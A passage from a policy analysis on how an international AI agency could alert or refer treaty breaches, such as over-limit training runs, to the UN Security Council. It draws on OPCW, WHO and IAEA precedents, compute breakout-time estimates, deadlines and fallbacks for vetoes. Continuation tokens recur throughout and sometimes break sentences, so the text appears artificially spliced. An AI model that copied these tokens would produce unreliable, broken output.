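The OPCW's director-general has less freedom, because he also needs his Executive Council's mandate. Fernando Arias briefed the Security Council on 7 February 2023, after OPCW investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. For Syria, the reports that the Security Council requested in resolution 2118 gave the OPCW's head something close to a direct line. An AI agency's head should have a direct line for every state from the start.

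### The World Health Organization's alarm

Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general first consults the country concerned. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general takes advice from a committee of outside experts before deciding. Neither the country nor the committee can block the decision. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it.

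Governments can tolerate one official making the declaration alone because it involves no accusation and the accompanying recommendations are not binding. An AI alert should have both features.

The Ebola outbreak of 2014 shows that this power does not guarantee speed. Doctors Without Borders called the epidemic "totally out of control" on 20 June, but the WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August. An independent panel later found the delay unjustifiable. The Council took another 41 days to treat the outbreak as a threat to peace. Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014) attributes the push for an emergency meeting to the American ambassador, then the Council's president, and not to the WHO.

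The WHO's head, Margaret Chan, briefed the Council at that meeting, on 18 September. The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which cited the WHO's declaration and determined that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The resolution had 134 co-sponsors, then a record. However, some members, particularly Russia, thought the General Assembly should lead on Ebola, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing and Consultations on Ebola* (2014).

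The Council would find it harder to agree on an AI alert than on Ebola. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked the UN for help with Ebola, whereas a government hiding a training run would deny that there was anything to discuss.

### The emergency platform that states did not approve

In 2021 Guterres proposed a broader mechanism, an Emergency Platform that would convene automatically in response to what he called complex global shocks, meaning sudden catastrophes that no state can handle alone, according to the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*. A later UN policy brief described the platform as a set of protocols to activate when needed, not a standing body. Governments' criticisms led to changes in successive drafts of the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Shortly before the adoption,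 the Stimson Center noted that the question of who could trigger the platform would remain.

Action 54(a) of the pact is only a request that the UN "consider approaches" to such shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with governments. The pact did not create the platform. By mid-2025, UN officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year.

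Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect similar resistance to any plan to convene states automatically, including proposals to do so when AI systems reach certain capabilities. A power to alert the Council about specific facts under one treaty is much narrower, and governments may find it easier to accept.

### Speed against false alarms

The main reason to let the head act alone is that a board can be slow for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Its members may be waiting for instructions from their capitals, protecting an ally or hoping that talks will succeed. An alert from the head would inform the Council without waiting for the board, which would keep its power to decide whether the state had broken the treaty.

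U Thant, Secretary-General from 1961 to 1971, thought nothing could be "more divisive or useless" than invoking Article 99 when the Council had no real prospect of agreeing on anything positive. Walter Dorn, a UN scholar quoted in JURIST, says that if the major powers have not raised a threat themselves, they usually do not want anyone else to. On AI, those powers include the states most likely to be the subject of an alert. An agency head who angered them could lose funding and access without achieving anything.

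A false alarm could also do harm outside the Council. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA board's finding of June 2025, and Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. An AI agency that named a data centre in an alert might likewise give a hostile government an excuse to bomb it. The inspected state would then have a reason to stop cooperating, even if the agency had done nothing wrong.

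False alarms would also be common if the threshold for an alert were too low. Suppose developers carried out 1,000 large training runs in a year, two of them prohibited. If monitoring detected both but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the lawful runs, the agency would have twelve suspicious cases, ten of them lawful. An agency head who sent all twelve to the Council would soon lose its attention.

These objections are good reasons to limit the power, but the case for having it is stronger. The Council can ignore a mistaken alert and the agency can correct it, but if the board doesn't meet until the training run has finished, it cannot undo the delay.

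### Designing the alert

The treaty should require two separate pieces of evidence for an alert. One could be a fact the agency can record directly, such as a refusal of entry or a monitoring device that stops reporting. The other could be a sign of prohibited activity, such as unusual electricity use. In the hypothetical case above, a second check that cleared nine of the ten innocent runs would leave three alerts, two of them justified.

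Some alerts would depend on tests of what a model can do, and governments would have to accept these tests beforehand. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Guterres, speaking to the Council on 24 November 2026, called for common methods of evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier AI.

The board should not be able to stop an alert, because the accused state's allies could then block it just by delaying a vote. The board should receive the alert at the same time as the Council and be free to send its own comments. If two-thirds of the board later considered the alert unfounded, they could declare it closed, but the original would stay on file.

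The head might also choose not to alert the Council. Mohamed ElBaradei openly opposed a finding against Iran in 2005, and an official with similar doubts could send nothing. If the chief inspector made a written request for an alert, the head should have to send the alert or give the board written reasons for refusing.

Whether to keep the head's warnings confidential is a harder choice. A private warning lets a government back down without humiliation, and the Council has some experience with them. In late 2010 it began regular briefings at which the UN's political chief could raise any serious concern, including matters not on the Council's agenda, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019). But secrecy also makes it easier to do nothing. In July 1971 U Thant sent the Council's president a confidential memorandum about the growing danger on the border between India and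 East Pakistan. He published it on 3 December, the day full-scale war broke out between India and Pakistan.

The treaty could keep an alert confidential for two days and then require the agency to publish a summary. The summary should leave out the site's exact location and anything that would help someone copy or attack the site. If the state admitted inspectors within those two days, the summary could report that too.

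### Protecting the official from dismissal

An official who can embarrass powerful governments needs protection from them. In 2002 the United States set out to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, less than two years after member states had renewed his term by acclamation. It accused him of poor financial management and of damaging staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have complicated the American case for war.

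The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes how Bustani was removed. In March an American motion calling on him to resign won only 17 of the 28 votes it needed in the Executive Council, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the conference, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed him with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

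The tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, set the dismissal aside in July 2003. It found the stated reasons extremely vague and held that member states could not dismiss an agency's head at will, because this would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Dismissal might be justified for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had had a new head for about a year.

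An AI treaty should put that hearing before the dismissal. It could allow removal only for grave misconduct or incapacity, after an independent panel had confirmed the facts and two-thirds of all members had voted for removal. Abstentions would then have the same effect as votes against removal, and the 48 votes to remove Bustani would have fallen far short. A single long term would also help, since an official who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the largest states. None of this would stop a major contributor from withholding money, which Bustani said the United States had threatened to do.

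### A locked door during a suspected training run

Suppose an AI treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations and gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors. On 3 May inspectors arrive at a data centre whose electricity use suggests that about 100,000 chips have been running since 10 April. Guards turn them away, and the government says foreign military threats make a visit impossible. Iran similarly told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Such a claim may be sincere, especially from a state whose sites have been bombed.

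If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the site completes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. A single run would have used about 0.83 × 10²⁶ by the time the deadline passed on 4 May, and it would cross the limit on about 9 May. If the board's next meeting was on 20 May, a referral would come too late to stop the run. The head could send an alert on 4 May instead:

> Inspectors requested entry to a declared data centre on 3 May. The host government refused, citing a military threat, and the deadline for entry has passed. Electricity use is consistent with about 100,000 chips running since 10 April. The Agency does not know what they are computing. If they are training a single model, the run could exceed the treaty limit on about 9 May. The Agency has offered to examine the chips' usage logs remotely.

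A treaty party on the Council would then request a meeting, where members could press the state to pause the run or accept the remote check. If the state or an ally held a veto, the Council could probably do little more. But governments that supplied the site with chips or cloud services would have the same facts and could act without waiting for the Council.

If the chips turned out to be running weather forecasts, the alert would still have been accurate, because it reported only a refusal and a level of electricity use. The agency would publish the explanation, and the board would then only have to decide whether the refusal itself had broken the treaty.

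## Setting deadlines: how long referrals take and how fast AI moves

None of the referral clauses compared earlier specifies how soon an agency must go to the Council. The table shows how many days each stage took in five cases and the date it ended. The last three columns count days from the finding.

| Case and first sign of a breach | To the finding | Finding to referral | Finding to first resolution | Finding to first UN sanctions |
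|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: discrepancy in its declaration, about September 1992 | About 200 (1 April 1993) | Within 7 | 40 (11 May 1993) | 4,944 (14 October 2006) |
| Iran: exile group's disclosure, 14 August 2002 | 1,137 (24 September 2005) | 133 (4 February 2006) | 310 (31 July 2006) | 455 (23 December 2006) |
| Syria's reactor: Israeli air raid, 6 September 2007 | 1,372 (9 June 2011) | 0 (same resolution) | None | None |
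| Syria's chemical weapons: Ghouta attack, 21 August 2013 | 26 (16 September 2013) | No referral | 11 (27 September 2013) | None |
| Iran: failures to cooperate, from 2019 | About six years (12 June 2025) | 454 (9 September 2026) | None by 27 October 2026 | 107 (27 September 2025) |

The counts depend on the starting date. Accounts differ by a month or two on when inspectors first noticed North Korea's discrepancy. The United States shared its intelligence on the Syrian reactor with the IAEA only in April 2008, 231 days after the raid. For Syria's chemical weapons, the count starts when the UN mission confirmed the Ghouta attack, because no treaty body had yet ruled.

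The IAEA's board made its latest finding against Iran in June 2025, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Some accounts date the finding to June 2026, but the board only cited it then, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### Why some cases moved quickly

In the fast cases, governments were working to a date the Council had not chosen. North Korea had given three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT, so the Council had until 12 June 1993 to persuade it to stay. In 2013 the United States was threatening to bomb Syria, and it had already agreed the main terms of Syria's disarmament with Russia before the Council began drafting its resolution.

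The sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 because of a deadline in an earlier resolution. In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was breaking the 2015 nuclear deal. The Council then had 30 days to vote to keep the old sanctions lifted. The Council did not do so, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*. The IAEA's board referred the case almost a year later.

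The Council also tended to demand little in the resolutions it passed quickly. The 1993 resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit inspectors, but threatened no penalty, and China abstained. The Council imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test of October 2006, when North Korea already had the weapon the inspections were meant to prevent.

The board chose the long delay in Iran's latest case. In June 2025 it acknowledged that a report to the Council was "required" but postponed deciding on its "timing and content". It postponed the report again in September and November to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). Preparing the file can't explain the delay. When the board acted, it asked the director-general to send its new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report, according to IntelliNews'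 *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

A faster referral might not have helped much. Israel attacked the day after the finding, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, as A News reported. On 18 November 2026, 524 days after the finding, Grossi said Iran had still not accounted for its declared nuclear material, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The IAEA normally aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in roughly that time.

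That one-month goal is a useful model for AI. The IAEA derives it from breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the prohibited capability once it starts. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same reasoning. Its enrichment limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, while a dispute could go through the deal's own procedure and the Council in about 65 days.

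### AI breakout time

For a limit on training compute, breakout time is the limit divided by the number of operations a data centre completes each second. Take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If they run at 40 per cent of that speed:

- 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 25,300 seconds, or about 7 hours
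- 10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

Whether a referral can matter therefore depends on the limit chosen. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would take five years to reach the banned level, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find them.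 A large monitored data centre could reach it within hours, so the draft initially gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

These figures are rough. Faster new chips shorten the times, as do calculations at lower precision, which can double a chip's speed. Hardware failures and poor coordination between chips lengthen them. A developer that crosses a compute limit also does not necessarily have a dangerous system, because the run may fail, and a model usually needs further training and testing before it is useful.

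### How much AI changes during a referral

Other AI developers can also advance during a long referral. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that task length doubles "roughly every four months".

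If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about thirteen-fold (3.7 doublings) in the 455 days between the 2005 finding against Iran and the first sanctions. With a doubling time of 196 days, the increase would be about five-fold, and with 89 days, about 35-fold.

These estimates don't measure danger, and a model that can handle tasks thirteen times as long is not thirteen times as dangerous. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. The trend also describes models from leading developers, not those a government might build in secret. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has held for the newest models.

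Better algorithms matter more directly to a treaty because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over 455 days, it would fall to between a half and an eighth of its starting level. By the time the Council acted, a violator might be able to reproduce the prohibited system without crossing the original compute limit.

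Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel regularly revise compute limits, using broad tests of what models trained with less compute can do. An agency should let this work continue while a referral is pending, but it should judge the accused state by the limit in force when the training run began. Otherwise, the state could fairly complain that the rules had changed.

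### Copies of a finished model

Once training is over, a decision may come too late to undo the breach. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Someone could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Inspectors could later seize the data centre and still not know how many copies had left it.

A copied model is less useful without chips to run it on. Controls on large data centres could stop a violator from running thousands of copies at once, even if they could not recover the weights. The Council could therefore still act usefully after a breach, but a treaty should aim to stop the training run before the model is worth copying.

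### When a violator must build first

The calculations above assume that the chips are already installed. A government without them would first have to buy or smuggle them, secure a power supply and construct a building. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3.1 billion. The site would draw well over 100 megawatts, and its construction could be seen by satellite.

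Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want to intervene before training begins, at the chokepoints where companies make, distribute and provide access to chips. They mention proposals to regulate clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed that would take about 101,000 H100s running at full capacity. An agency can check a cluster against such a limit by counting its chips before anyone uses them.

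Construction can still be quick. xAI says it built its first 100,000-chip data centre in 122 days, in an existing factory in Memphis. Suppose a hidden project moved at that pace and satellites spotted it after 30 days. If the board took 30 days to make a finding, the secretariat took one day to send it, and the Council took 40 days to act, as it did on North Korea, the resolution would arrive on day 101. At the pace of Iran's case in 2005 and 2006, the Council would not yet have received the report.

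The most likely violators may not need to build anything, because the leading AI states already have data centres large enough for a prohibited run. An operator could switch chips from serving customers to training, and the building would look the same from outside. Referring an undeclared site during construction makes sense because it gives early warning, but it offers little protection against a declared site that changes its use.

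### A time budget for each step

An AI treaty needs one set of deadlines for construction and a much shorter one for a training run already under way. The time budget below is for 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that electricity use or monitoring devices reveal an unexplained run after five days.

| Step | Time allowed | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the run | 5 days | 5 |
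| The state admits inspectors or opens its usage logs | 1 day | 6 |
| If it refuses, the agency's head orders a pause and alerts the Council | Same day | 6 |
| The board hears the state and votes on non-compliance | 7 days | 13 |
| The secretariat sends the file and the UN circulates it | 1 day | 14 |
| The Council meets | 2 days | 16 |
| The run crosses the limit if nobody has stopped it | | 29 |

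Within 13 days, the Council would have to agree on a response and governments would have to carry it out. The 2013 resolution on Syria, adopted 11 days after the UN mission's confirmation, would just fit within that period, but the 1993 resolution on North Korea would not. If monitoring took 20 days to detect the run, the Council would first meet on day 31, after the run had crossed the limit.

These deadlines are tight but plausible. The OPCW's Executive Council agreed in 2013 to meet within 24 hours if Syria failed to cooperate, and the Security Council met within two days of each of the four letters that expressly invoked Article 99. The board's seven-day deadline is the hardest to defend. Delegations would have to read technical evidence, consult their capitals and hear the accused state, and small ones would struggle. A rushed board might also make a wrong finding, or refuse to make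 a correct one. But a longer deadline would leave the Security Council almost no time, so it would be better to have the board decide less in the first seven days. It could decide only whether the state had refused access or defied the pause, then take another month to judge how serious the breach was.

A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. The IAEA's board had a duty to report Iran to the Security Council and repeatedly put it off, because delay had no consequence. Under an AI treaty, if the board has not voted by the seventh day, the secretariat should still send the facts to the Council, with a note that the board has reached no finding.

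The treaty should leave some room for diplomacy, since the IAEA board's wish to give Iran more time was not unreasonable in itself. It could let the AI agency's board postpone a referral for 14 days at a time, but only while the training run stays halted and inspectors can confirm it.

### Steps that cannot wait for the Council

No time budget of this kind works at the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A 100,000-chip data centre would finish a run of that size 17 hours before the one-day deadline for entry, even if monitoring detected it at once. Under a low limit, control has to be in place before a run starts, through permanent monitoring, prior approval or restrictions built into the chips.

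Even with 29 days available, several steps have to come before any vote in New York:

- The operator must preserve its logs and keep the model's weights on site from the moment the agency asks about a run.
- The agency's head must be able to order a temporary pause without the board's approval.
- Suppliers must stop delivering chips and providing cloud services or technical support if the state ignores the pause.

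The suppliers' part is the most important, because a government willing to refuse inspectors may also ignore an order to stop. A ban on new chips would not affect a run on chips already installed. Al Ramiah and colleagues list a stronger option, offline licensing, under which a chip needs a fresh licence to keep working. If each licence lasted seven days, the agency could stop a run within a week by declining to renew, even if a Council member vetoed action. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

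A power to stop a data centre this quickly will sometimes halt lawful work. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, pausing 100,000 of them for a day would waste $4.8 million. The agency should have a fund to compensate operators that cooperated and turned out to be innocent. The pause should also end automatically after 14 days unless the board extends it. Without these safeguards, governments would be right to worry that a rival could use a false tip to shut down their largest data centres.

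Lasting sanctions and orders to states outside the treaty can wait for the Council. The Council may also be able to act in time on an undeclared site that is still under construction, which is the best reason to refer such a site as soon as the host government refuses to explain it.

The deadlines should be in the same annex as the compute thresholds, and the board should recalculate them at least once a year. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, a run would cross the limit in three days instead of 29, and the Council would hold its first meeting almost two weeks later.

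## Planning for a deadlocked Council

A permanent member can veto action even when a referral reaches the Council on time. When the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to report Iran, its members knew that Russia and China could block any new sanctions. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that observers saw the move as largely symbolic. The case is the best recent test of whether a referral still helps enforcement when few people expect the Council to act.

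### The referral of Iran

The table lists the main votes, in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Body and proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board: find Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Adopted |
| 19 September 2025 | Council: keep UN sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Council: extend the sanctions relief to April 2026 | 4–9–2 | Failed |
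| 20 November 2025 | IAEA board: demand information and access | 19–3–12 | Adopted |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board: report Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | Adopted |
| 17 September 2026 | Council: renew the expert panel on the sanctions | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 27 October 2026 | Council: hold a meeting after the referral | 11–2–2 | Adopted, because no veto applies |

The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the finding, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi maintained in his report of 13 November 2026 that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published the report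 in Persian.

Inspections nearly resumed that autumn. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. UN sanctions returned 18 days later. On 20 November the board demanded information and access, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

In its resolution of June 2026, the IAEA board cited its finding of June 2025 and made no new one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* also traces the referral to the 2025 finding. The Arms Control Association, however, describes the resolution as a new finding, based on Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026) mentions only a demand for information and access.

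The date matters because Iran's main defence is that military strikes made inspections impossible. That might excuse Iran for refusing access after June 2025, but not for its failures in the previous six years. A referral should therefore specify which breach it relies on and when the board found it.

The last two votes in the table had the same count but opposite results because only the 27 October vote was procedural. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan (2026), which gives the same count as A News, reports that Western governments and Bahrain had requested the October meeting. The Council had split 11–2–2 over its agenda on 12 March (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*) and again on 10 July (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*). Both of those votes came before the referral and concerned the Council's older resolutions on Iran.

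The October meeting did not lead to the inspectors' return. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reported that Iran, China and Russia told the board in November that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks had ended and Iran had credible assurances against new ones.

### How snapback reversed the effect of the veto

The sanctions had returned a year before the referral through a mechanism in resolution 2231, with which the Council endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015. This snapback has four steps:

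1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. A period of 30 days begins. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution.
4. Unless the Council adopts it before the 30 days are over, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

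Normally a permanent member can protect an ally by vetoing sanctions. Under resolution 2231, Iran's allies had to win a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and any of the other permanent members could veto that resolution. Even if Russia and China had persuaded all ten elected members to join them, France alone could still have brought the sanctions back.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025, and the draft resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed without a veto. It won only four of the nine votes it needed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Guyana and South Korea abstained, which helped to restore the sanctions, although abstaining in a vote to impose sanctions would have helped Iran. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's terms by six months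 to allow more time for talks, and their proposal got the same four votes.

Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 under conditions that an AI treaty could not reproduce. Both had already voted for the Council's sanctions on Iran, and snapback would only restore those sanctions after the deal gave Iran relief from them. No UN sanctions over AI exist, so the Council would first have to adopt some, such as a ban on chip exports to any state that refused the agency's inspectors, and then suspend them. The permanent members would probably ask for an exemption, because the sanctions might one day apply to them.

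### Why the sanctions returned without a working committee

Russia and China have never accepted that the snapback took place. They argue that the United States lost any right to use it by leaving the deal in 2018, and that the three European governments lost theirs by breaking their own commitments. The British representative replied that resolution 2231 requires only a participant's notification. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, almost all the other Council members rejected the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The three European states were still participants in 2025.

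Russia and China had a second argument, based on the expiry date. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the sanctions returned, and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue was due to end with it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that on 17 September 2026 the Russian delegation told the Council that the Council had finished with the issue and removed it from its list. But under resolution 2231, neither the resolution nor the Council's consideration of the issue ends on the expiry date if the old sanctions have already returned. The second argument therefore works only if the snapback was invalid, and the resolution gave nobody the authority to rule on that.

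The dispute has not stopped most governments from treating the sanctions as law, but it has severely weakened the UN's ability to supervise them. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran, known as the 1737 Committee, includes all fifteen members and works by consensus, so Russia and China could block its work without casting a veto. By September 2026 it had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News. It had no chair, and Pakistan's delegate had complained in March that the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees.

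The expert panel's mandate expired before the panel had any members. China and Russia rejected eight candidates whom the UN secretariat had proposed in April, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The snapback had authorised the panel for only one year, so renewing it required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto.

Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. Snapback failed that test, but the test is severe, because governments that accept the snapback can apply an arms embargo and asset freezes without a panel. They may also monitor the sanctions themselves. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026)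 mentions a possible team including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, like the one governments set up after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can investigate, but Russia and China are unlikely to trust its reports.

### Reasons to refer a case despite an expected veto

A referral puts the agency's finding before every government, including those without inspectors or intelligence services able to check the facts. Governments can then cite it in other disputes. At a Council meeting in December 2025, the US representative defended the restored sanctions by citing the IAEA board's reaffirmation of Iran's non-compliance, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*. But the United States used the board's finding nine months before the formal report, so some of the benefit came from the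 finding alone.

The referral also gave the Council a reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on the snapback. Even if Russia was right that resolution 2231 had expired, the IAEA Statute still required the board to report non-compliance, and the Charter allowed the Council to consider the report. A new agency's referral could similarly remain valid if the political deal around it collapsed.

Public debate is a smaller benefit. Russia and China had to oppose the October meeting openly, and they lost the vote. Grossi then told the Council that Iran was withholding information about undamaged facilities as well as bombed ones. This weakened Iran's defence, since danger at bombed sites doesn't explain missing reports about intact ones. But members had already discussed the referral at a meeting on the sanctions committee on 10 September, the day after the board's vote.

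A finding can also support measures that states take on their own. A government is usually free to stop selling chips to another country, unless a trade agreement or contract prevents it. If it has an obligation to the other country, international law may allow it to suspend that obligation in response to a breach, which is called a countermeasure. A government that takes a countermeasure does so at its own risk, because the countermeasure is unlawful if there was no breach. An impartial finding reduces that risk. A finding does not give any state a right to use force, and the treaty should say so.

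Expectations about vetoes can also be wrong. In February 2006 Russia and China both voted on the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Council, and over the next four years they voted in the Council for sanctions. If an agency's board referred only the cases it thought would succeed, it would have to guess what deals the permanent members might later make, and a permanent member protecting the accused state could stop a referral by threatening a veto.

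### What a blocked referral can cost

Gauquelin and Zappei reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility". Failure in the Council can also do harm, because a government that sees Iran refuse inspectors for more than a year without new UN penalties may conclude that it could do the same.

The threat of referral had also lost most of its force by the time the board acted. In 2005 Iran still had UN sanctions to fear. By September 2026 those sanctions had been back for almost a year, so the main consequence of a referral had already happened. An agency that wants to bargain with the threat of referral has to use it before the penalties arrive by another route.

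The accused state may respond by cooperating less. Iran did this after the 2006 referral, and it ended the Cairo agreement on the day of the board's resolution in November 2025. It seems not to have done so after the September 2026 referral. JNS reports that inspectors worked at the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 12 to 15 September, within a week of the referral, and Grossi said on 27 October that they were there again. But Iran had already closed its most sensitive sites, so it had little access left to withdraw. An agency whose inspectors still had wide access would risk more by making a referral.

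Governments may also come to see inspectors as a party to the conflict. In September 2026, China, Russia and Iran said that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, argued that the country's enemies had bombed the inspected facilities and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, answered that IAEA inspectors had managed to work throughout the war in Ukraine, which she called a worse war zone. Her comparison has limits, because Ukraine wants the inspectors there.

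Gharibabadi's complaint points to a gap that an AI treaty could fill. After an attack on a data centre, the treaty could suspend the deadline for physical entry while the site is dangerous, but still require the state to supply a written account and whatever remote data it can within a few days. A state that really couldn't admit inspectors would then have a way to show this, while a state that was hiding something would have to refuse to provide the account and data as well.

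On balance, an agency should refer a serious breach even when it expects a veto. The losses in Iran's case came mostly from the war and from the board's delay, and withholding a finding would hardly have made the IAEA look less political to the governments on the other side. But the benefits of referral were also small, so most of the clause's intended pressure has to come from measures that do not need the Council's vote.

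### Fallbacks a clause can contain

The simplest fallback is for the agency to impose its own penalties, as the OPCW did on Syria. An AI treaty could provide that if the Council took no decision within 14 days of a referral, the referred state would automatically lose a benefit such as access to the agency's shared computing centres. Its allies on the Council would then gain nothing for it by delaying a decision.

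The agency should report to the General Assembly at the same time as it refers a case to the Council, as the IAEA's board requested for Iran. Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It debated the September veto on 1 October, ten working days later, and China's deputy ambassador blamed the deadlock on American policy towards Iran. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president said this procedure cannot replace effective action by the Council. The procedure also does not apply if members expect a veto and never put a draft to the vote. A separate report from the agency avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the Council proceeds.

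The General Assembly may recommend collective measures under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution if a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace. Nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, and the Council did so over Russia's opposition three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 1951, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that all states stop supplying China with arms, petroleum and other strategic goods. It could recommend an embargo on AI chips in the same way, although no state would have to comply.

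Measures agreed in advance are potentially the strongest fallback, provided that the treaty's parties and not the Council adopt them. The dispute over Iran suggests several precautions:

- The agency's head should trigger the measures by certifying a fact, such as a refused inspection. A government that gives notice invites arguments about its own conduct, as the three European states discovered.
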